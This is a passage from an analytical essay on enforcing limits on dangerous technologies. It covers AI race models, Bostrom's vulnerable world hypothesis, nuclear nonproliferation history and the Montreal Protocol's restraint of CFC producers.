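*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse does not affect every group of agents, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. This is fair, but to adjust correctly they need some idea of how many others could act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* instead argues from history that dissidents have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the record is unclear and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgment of most of his peers. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember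 than failures, or that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this. Even if dissidents have a good record on reversible decisions, that would be weak evidence about irreversible ones.

### Racing teams and what they know

Competition can add actors and make each one more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

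A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. The number of teams matters because of how the costs and benefits of cutting corners arise. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. It adds danger only if that team wins, and the chance of that is 1/*n*. In a larger field, a team is more willing to gamble because it will probably not be the one whose AI goes wrong.

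Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when all of them know everyone's. With *e* at 0.5, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
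| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *μ* is 1, cutting corners can easily decide the race, and adding teams raises the risk in every row. When *μ* is 5, skill matters more, and the effect of adding teams depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. If everyone's capability is public, adding teams raises the risk, because the leader takes risks only when the runner-up is close behind and a larger field makes a close race more likely.

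Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. This complicates distributed enforcement, because inspectors who check that developers are keeping to a limit might also reveal how close the rivals are. But the model includes no treaty or punishment, so it can't be used to judge whether better enforcement would make up for that risk. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything. If second place is still valuable, teams have less reason to take risks.

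### The few who would choose destruction

Most developers in a race would regret a disaster, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers people who would cause one deliberately. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned physics research and confiscated glass, but the secret would eventually have come out. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, some would have done it.

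Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. If the share were exactly one in a million, a technology held by a million people chosen independently at random would have a 63% chance of being in the hands of at least one such actor.

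Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as killing 15% of humanity or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

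The number of attackers needed to cause the harm depends on how much damage each can do. In Bostrom's example of a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, one group would be enough. He contrasts both cases with a much worse version of global warming, in which many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of people drove cars or felled trees.

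Persuasion and deterrence therefore work less well against the apocalyptic residual, the people who want mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one willing attacker or thousands, and halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. His estimate is speculative, and he says little about whether these people are competent enough to succeed. At least one group has had the motive, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought both nuclear and biological weapons.

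Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require both strong global governance and policing able to intercept almost anyone preparing an attack. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously records them, and calculates that at about $140 per person each year it would cost less than 1% of world output. He accepts that such a system could make totalitarian rule easier.

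Distributed enforcement among states would not be enough against this threat, because governments could keep every promise to each other and still miss a small group at home. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns of the drawbacks of extraordinary restrictions. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it has been enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

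### Defending against the defector

A single defector may do little harm if others have already prepared for what it can do. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the large investors who reach a dangerous capability first could build defences before it spreads, such as software that detects attacks by weaker AI systems. These defences correspond to the inner dike in Brooks's version of the island. A latecomer would have the same AI system that was dangerous a year earlier, but fewer targets would be vulnerable to it.

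In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, responds to the argument that there are enough bad actors to make the spread of dangerous capabilities intolerable. She prefers using what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, to pursuing nonproliferation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the path to harm into development, use, initial harm and wider impact. Restraint works mainly on development, but adaptation can still help at later stages. For instance, better security can defeat a cyberattack, and backups can limit the damage from one that succeeds.

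Faster adaptation shortens the period in which a defection could cause harm. If 300 independent actors each have a 1% chance a year of misusing a capability, the risk of at least one misuse is 95% when defences take a year to build and 22% when they take a month. This period begins when the actors gain the capability, so a long enough delay before then could allow defences to be built in time to prevent the harm altogether.

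An early test came in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners, according to The Hacker News (2026). In its first month it found more than 10,000 candidate flaws in important software. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws, 1,094 of them serious, and that developers had patched 97.

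These figures show that finding flaws quickly is only part of the defence. Developers must also fix them, and users must install the fixes, before attackers have similar models. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Open-weight models have recently caught up even sooner on average. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is Here* says defenders may win in the long run because repairs scale better than attacks, but it raises concerns about the transition.

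A head start is also more useful if the supply of weaknesses is limited. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that the early findings suggest it is. Mythos found one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a heavily tested operating system. Finding a thousand such flaws would have suggested that the supply was practically endless and that patching one would make little difference.

Biology may be less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Leading developers will not always discover a danger first. AlphaFold, an early protein-structure model, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, so a small developer's specialised model could be the first to have a dangerous biological capability. Large developers can also miss dangerous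 abilities in their own models.

The defenders' lead matters too, and a limit on frontier training could shrink it. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, levels beyond which more compute brings little benefit, so smaller actors catch up when the leaders reach one. An agreed limit would have a similar effect by holding back the developers who obey it, and a secret violator could pass them. Those developers might still have more chips for running defensive models, and they could use the pause to repair software or prepare for pandemics. If they did neither, the limit would delay the danger without making a later defection less harmful.

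## Nuclear weapons: many states able, nine armed

Nuclear weapons are the longest test so far of whether states can keep one another from a dangerous technology. Since 1945 the number of states able to build a bomb has grown from one to several dozen, yet only nine have bombs today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The group that needed policing included every state that might have armed itself, so the low count is not proof that small groups are easier to police. Forecasters once expected many more states to arm themselves.

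### Forecasts of a crowded nuclear world

Four countries had the bomb in March 1963, when President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that 15, 20 or 25 might have it in the 1970s. He called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard", according to the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

Kennedy was drawing on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, describes the study in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow, because the weapons might come to cost only a half to a fifth as much.

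Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had acquired nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s, so he was eventually right about half of them. His larger mistake was to overestimate how many other countries would follow. Only two states outside the list, Pakistan and North Korea, have acquired nuclear weapons since he wrote.

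Most experts at the time made the same mistake. Moeed Yusuf, whom Robichaud cites, found that an overwhelming majority of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 treated further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, said in 1960 that every country able to make the bomb had made it. He generalised from three cases and assumed that only a lack of ability held other countries back.

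*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) gives the fullest count of national nuclear weapons programmes. Some 31 countries at least explored a programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine armed states. Fourteen countries explored a programme without launching one, and another seven launched one without acquiring deliverable weapons. Well over a hundred others have no known record of exploring a programme.

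### Counting the states that could

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Making the other parts of the bomb also takes skill, but a state with neither material cannot build one.

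In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan (2010) reviewed several attempts to count the states that could build a bomb. A team led by Albert Wohlstetter sorted countries by how long each would need to build one. Stephen Meyer scored countries on industry and expertise, and Richard Stoll later updated Meyer's list. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave a round number in a 2004 speech.

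| Estimate | Year | States | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlstetter | 1977 | 9 | Could build a bomb within a year, using material they already had |
| Wohlstetter | 1977 | 24 | The same nine, plus 15 with a reactor that would need about four years |
| Meyer | 1982 | 34 | Had the industry, the specialists and their own uranium |
| Stoll | 1992 | 48 | Had the industry and specialists, assuming anyone could buy uranium |
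| ElBaradei | 2004 | 40 or more | Had the know-how, but not necessarily the material |

The count rose from 34 to 48 partly because Stoll changed the method. Meyer required a country to have uranium deposits, but Stoll assumed that every country could buy uranium on the world market. People who quoted ElBaradei's figure often left out the condition he attached to it. Greenpeace, for example, said that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within months.

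Meyer and Stoll also relied on rough substitutes for things they could not measure. They assumed a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had explosives and electronics specialists if it either made cars or both assembled cars and made radios or televisions. By these standards North Korea was not capable of building a bomb in 1992, although it had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher score than North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first test.

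Sagan's main complaint is that these studies confuse two questions. One is whether a country could eventually build a bomb without outside help. The other is how soon it could have one if it decided today, which he calls latency. Latency also depends on the kind of weapon. Outside observers often say that Japan would need six months to a year, but an internal Japanese study reportedly estimated three to five years because it assumed that Japan would want a warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

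The estimates of 34 to 48 are therefore reasonable guides to how many states had the industrial base for a long programme, but they greatly overstate how many were close to building a bomb. Even by Wohlstetter's much stricter count, nine states were within a year of a bomb in 1977, and only South Africa went on to build one.

### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

Building a nuclear weapon takes a smaller industrial base now than it did for the first bombs. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly by gaseous diffusion. This process pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. At its wartime peak, the diffusion plant employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Krass writes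 in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that after the war people assumed only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford such plants.

A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas in a fast rotor, which throws the heavier molecules outwards. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, estimates that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes him as writing that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

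Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He examined centrifuge development in twenty countries. Fourteen succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014), and more than a dozen developed the technology independently (MIT News' *3 Questions*). Several of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

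American officials had early warning of this. A report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. The National Security Archive has published the declassified report.

A state needs more than money to build a bomb. Sagan cites figures from a 2005 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study in which 18 countries had shown interest in centrifuges but only seven had produced more than a few grams of enriched uranium, which took them 14 years on average. Some of the other 11 may have lost interest, so the figures don't show how many tried and failed. Kemp himself accepts that a government must be able to run a research programme, which Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not do well. Sagan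 adds that no country has built a bomb entirely alone. Even the United States and the Soviet Union had help from foreign scientists, and the Soviet Union also had spies.

A diffusion plant was expensive and conspicuous, but a small centrifuge plant is cheap and, according to Kemp, very hard to detect. He says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If a shortage of capable states had been the main restraint, the number of armed states should have risen quickly after that. Since India's test in 1974, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa has given them up.

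### Five restraints and whom they reach

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 members. Five are recognised nuclear powers, which promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and the others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew. The treaty has no means of punishing violations, so other governments must obstruct or penalise them.

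Supplier controls restrict exporters, and so limit buyers who cannot make what they need. After India's test, exporting states agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under international inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments then wrote the guidelines into national law to bind their own companies. Because only a few companies make advanced chips, governments could have similar leverage over AI developers. Nuclear export controls can slow a country that needs imports, but if Kemp is right, they cannot stop one that is prepared to build simple centrifuges at home.

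Inspections apply to treaty members without nuclear weapons. The IAEA originally checked only the sites and materials that governments declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. In response, the agency began looking for undeclared sites too and introduced stricter rules, which about 140 states have accepted. It still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Even so, CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections; North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

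Sanctions can hurt a state that relies on its programme's opponents for trade, aid or weapons, but they can do little to one that has already cut itself off. Security guarantees reduce a state's desire for a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in its own alliance. A guarantee also gives the protector leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw protection from one ally without abandoning the rest.

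States can use sabotage and military attack against programmes already under way. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 as well as the Syrian one, and the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iranian centrifuges. One willing government can take such measures without getting a large group to act. But they can start a war, and the target may decide that it needs a bomb more than before.

A state can impose any of these punishments without breaking the limit itself. Barrett's countries could punish a violator only by withdrawing their own cooperation, which hurt everyone, whereas Washington could withhold loans from one government without disrupting the rest of the treaty. Two of the treaty's many members, the United States and the Soviet Union, also carried much of the burden of enforcement during the Cold War. CSIS cites a formal model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the two superpowers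 colluded to stop their allies from arming.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have worked mostly by deterring governments from starting nuclear programmes, so their record looks poor if one counts only the cases in which they were imposed. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear programmes a credible threat. Governments that depended on the United States could foresee the harm from sanctions and did not start a programme. The governments that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

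Suppose 20 governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other five proceed, and sanctions then stop one of them. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20%, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments, or 80%.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. He found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. Sanctions could also halt a programme in progress if a dependent government had underestimated the chance of facing them. The cause is somewhat uncertain because exporters were tightening their own controls in the same decade.

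In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme brings a country technically closer to a bomb, but it attracts monitoring and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. The most capable states can therefore be among the easiest to deter, which a count of capable states would not show.

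### Did the treaty restrain its members?

Treaty members rarely build nuclear weapons, but this may be because countries that don't want them join readily. Suppose 90 countries with no interest in the bomb signed and ten that wanted it stayed out. No member would arm itself, even if the treaty had no effect. Some scholars believe the NPT mostly sorts countries in this way.

Statistical studies disagree on whether membership in the treaty is linked to less proliferation. Of 13 studies, six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Governments hide when their programmes began, and there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two countries can change a result.

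In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the sorting problem by estimating how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and comparing members with similar non-members. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while non-members had a 6.65% chance, almost six times as high.

This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but it is not conclusive. Two countries that look alike in the data may differ in how much their leaders want a bomb, and leaders who want one have good reason to hide it. CSIS reports that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The inspection record also makes it hard to believe that the treaty merely attracted countries that did not want weapons. Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea all joined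 and then pursued weapons covertly, and inspections helped to expose some of them.

### The Khan network

Supplier controls failed most famously with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how he copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company, then used them and his European contacts to build a plant in Pakistan. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

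Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans Khan sold slowed his buyers down, contrary to the usual view that he sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, and his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. An engineer working from the blueprints could see which metal a part needed, but not why the designers had chosen it or how precisely the part had to fit.

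Khan's machine was also more difficult than it needed to be. It joined several rotor tubes with flexible bellows, whereas a simpler centrifuge uses one short tube. Pakistan had been working on the simpler type but dropped it for Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Khan's design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties, along with used and broken parts. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a machine with a new design until 2009.

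The shared design also made the programmes easier to detect, because an intelligence agency that learned to recognise one customer's orders could look for the same parts elsewhere. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted. Discovering the network exposed parts of its customers' programmes, and knowledge of the machines later helped those who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges.

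North Korea made better use of what it bought. It chose a superior Pakistani centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward. But the centrifuges have since contributed to its stockpile. Foreign agencies can trace parts only while a country has to import them, and MIT News reports that home production makes it harder for them to judge how fast the programme is growing.

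Others see the network as a plain failure of enforcement. The National Security Archive notes that an understanding among supplier states, in effect since 1960, did not prevent the theft or the spread of the technology to Pakistan and Iran. *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a 2004 Electricity Forum article, described the affair as apparently history's worst case of nuclear proliferation. In it, David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, warned that a buyer could still obtain the parts secretly.

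Montgomery's argument depends on what each buyer would have done without Khan. It is strongest for Pakistan, which gave up a simpler machine it was already developing. Libya's own institutions were its main obstacle, so it might have had no centrifuge programme without Khan, and the network probably made little difference there. Khan's technology may have delayed Iran by years, but a slow programme can still succeed if nobody stops it, and by the 2020s Iran had come close.

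### War on a state without the bomb

In February 2024 Iran's former nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared the country's nuclear capability to a car whose engine and gearbox were ready, though he said each part served its own purpose. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, higher than any other country without nuclear weapons. Many American officials thought Iran had become a threshold state, which *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines as one that has deliberately put itself within about three to six months of a bomb.

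The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, for the second time in under a year. Levite and Dalton expect governments to draw different lessons from the war. Iran's nuclear program was advanced enough to attract an attack, but Iran had no bomb to deter one. Some governments, including Iran's, may therefore decide that they need a bomb and that being close to having one is not enough. Others may decide that even getting close is too dangerous. By July Iran still had no bomb, and it is too early to know which lesson more governments will draw.

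The war also divided the treaty's members. Their five-yearly review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Russia had objected to the final text in 2022, and the United States in 2015. This is the single-veto problem again, since the 191 members decide by consensus and one determined government can prevent agreement.

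Iran was one obstacle, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. The failure to reach consensus does not change any state's legal duties, as a UN official stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). However, it makes it harder to persuade other states that their restraint is part of a fair exchange.

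American enforcement was weakening before the war. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argued that US policy was losing its effect because of a less favourable balance of power, polarised politics at home and reduced legitimacy abroad. Sanctions also work only if a government expects relief when it complies. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 deal that President Trump later abandoned. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum of security scholars, saw this as a sign of how tempted presidents are to drop their opponents' commitments.

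Some American allies are reconsidering their options because they fear that Washington will stop protecting them. Levite and Dalton report that Poland's president wants a security strategy "based on nuclear potential" and that many South Korean politicians favour developing the ability to build weapons. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law, though neither this change nor the Polish and South Korean positions amount to a decision to build a bomb.

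### Nine as a result

South Korea was already an industrial power before 2026, and the new interest in nuclear weapons comes mainly from doubts about protection. If these allies armed themselves, the number of possessors would rise with little change in the number of capable states. The number of possessors has stayed at nine partly because most governments did not want the bomb and partly because others penalized those that did, so the small number is at least as much a result of restraint as a cause of it.

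Having few nuclear-armed states can still help to keep the number small, because each state that stays unarmed gives its neighbours one less reason to arm. India's test in 1974 spurred Pakistan's programme, and Miller argues that fear of one programme prompting another led the United States to tighten its nonproliferation policy and apply it to friends as well as enemies. But this effect began with dozens of governments deciding not to build the bomb when they had, or could have acquired, the means. A limit on AI would need similar decisions from the actors able to break it, including companies that expect to profit from the technology and have no ally to defend them in exchange for giving it up.

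## Chlorofluorocarbons: a few large producers, then many hidden ones

The 1987 Montreal Protocol had to restrain private companies that earned money from the product it restricted, which makes it a closer parallel to AI than the nuclear treaties are. When governments signed it, a few large, well-known companies made most of the world's CFCs. About 25 years later, hidden factories began making a banned CFC, and nobody knows how many there were.

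### Who made CFCs

The most complete list of producers comes from an industry survey, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982). It lists 20 companies that reported on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types. Union Carbide had already stopped production, leaving 19, including a Canadian subsidiary of the American company DuPont. The survey did not cover two firms in India or the plants of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It assumed that China made none, although China produced both gases in unknown quantities, according to a United Nations Environment Programme paper (UNEP 1982). By the survey's estimates, the reporting companies made about 84% of the world total in 1981.

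The number of producing countries was similar. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) lists 13 treaty members that reported making CFCs or halons, a related group of fire-extinguishing chemicals, in 1986. One was the European Economic Community, and the industry survey shows plants in seven of its countries. Counting those seven separately and adding India and China gives about 20.

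The CFC business had fewer than half a dozen major producers, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). In the mid-1970s, DuPont alone had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The other American producers varied widely in size. When the US government later gave each firm an allowance, the *Code of Federal Regulations* set the baseline for CFC-11 at about 32,000 tonnes for DuPont, 23,000 for Allied-Signal and less than 1,700 for the American arm of the British company ICI.

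Consumption was concentrated too, as UNEP's figures show:

| Country or group | Share of world consumption of CFCs and halons, 1986 |
|---|---|
| United States | 28% |
| EEC | 27% |
| Japan | 11% |
| Soviet Union | 11% |
| Other countries that had joined the treaty by May 1991 | 16% |
| Countries still outside the treaty in May 1991 | 7% |

CFCs had far more users than producers, since the gases were used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, explains that negotiators chose to limit each country's production and trade because users were too scattered to monitor. There were so few producers that monitoring them constrained everyone who bought from them.

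### DuPont's change of position

In 1974, University of California chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. DuPont resisted restrictions at first. It helped pay for research, but asked officials to wait two or three years for the results and warned of the cost to the American economy. Consumer companies moved faster, with Johnson Wax announcing in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. In 1978, the US government banned nearly all aerosol uses.

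Most European governments did not follow, so their companies went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban. The ban reduced world production only temporarily. According to McDonald, the combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by companies that reported to the industry survey peaked at about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 and fell below 600,000 in 1982, but growth in other countries and other uses brought it back to 806,000 by 1987.

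DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the rest cost more than CFCs. No customer would pay extra while CFCs were legal, so in the early 1980s the company stopped funding the research. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. This "ozone hole" revived the threat of strict American rules. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began modelling the effects of rising CFC production and found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, the company announced its support for international limits.

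The change also made commercial sense. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with poor margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and each would require advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But the substitutes would have no market unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs everywhere.

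In March 1988, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Its executives said money had played no part in the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. It also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

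### How far concentration explains the agreement

There were so few major producers that one company could change the whole industry's position. DuPont's announcement in 1986 ended the industry's united opposition to international limits. European companies suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, but reluctantly accepted some constraint on production. Within months of the signing in 1987, 13 producers from around the world began to pool their safety tests of possible replacements.

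The producers also pooled their data. Each sent its output figures to an accounting firm, which published only the combined totals. The accountants did not check the figures independently, but DuPont's scientists used the data to find that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosols. Hundreds of small producers would have found it harder to compile such a record.

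But the industry was also concentrated in the 1970s, when it organised to fight regulation. Between then and 1986, the number of producers changed much less than their expected profits from a ban. Concentration made it easier for the industry to act together, but the prospect of selling substitutes gave the leading firms a reason to support a treaty. This fits the view that what actors stand to gain or lose matters at least as much as how many of them there are.

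Falkner adds that the producers' influence came from what he calls technological power. Governments relied on companies to tell them which replacements were feasible and how soon, so the companies' research decisions helped set the timetable. He does not think the companies were "in control", because their customers often chose other solutions. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's preferred substitute. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or to skip the cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113, their main solvent, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

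The users of CFCs were too varied to coordinate as the producers did, but they did not need to. Each electronics company that found an alternative made it easier for governments to agree on the next cut in production. Refrigeration manufacturers, who worked closely with the chemical companies, changed more slowly.

### How the Protocol enforces its limits

The 1987 text required members to cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by the end of the century. At later meetings, members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

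The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This protected early members from having to make cuts while most of the market stayed outside. It also made it difficult for the treaty to take effect without the largest consumers. On UNEP's figures, if the United States had refused to ratify, countries with about 93% of the remaining consumption would have had to ratify. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

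The restrictions on trade with non-members came in stages. From 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export these chemicals to them. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and then stop importing those products from non-members. By 1994, they had to decide whether to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included televisions and computers. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's main rules.

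Poorer countries needed a different incentive. They used little of the chemicals, but their consumption was growing, and a limit would make refrigeration more expensive just as more of their people could afford it. The original treaty gave them ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. It also called for rich countries to help with new technology, but set no amount. China and India stayed out, and McDonald reports that they were believed to be waiting for a firmer offer. In London in 1990, the industrial countries agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. They also promised easier access to the substitutes, but refused to force companies to license them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

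The London meeting also adopted a procedure for members that broke the rules. An elected committee of five members receives information about possible breaches, tries to settle them amicably and makes recommendations to the full meeting. Giving the job to five governments reduces the risk that every government will leave it to another.

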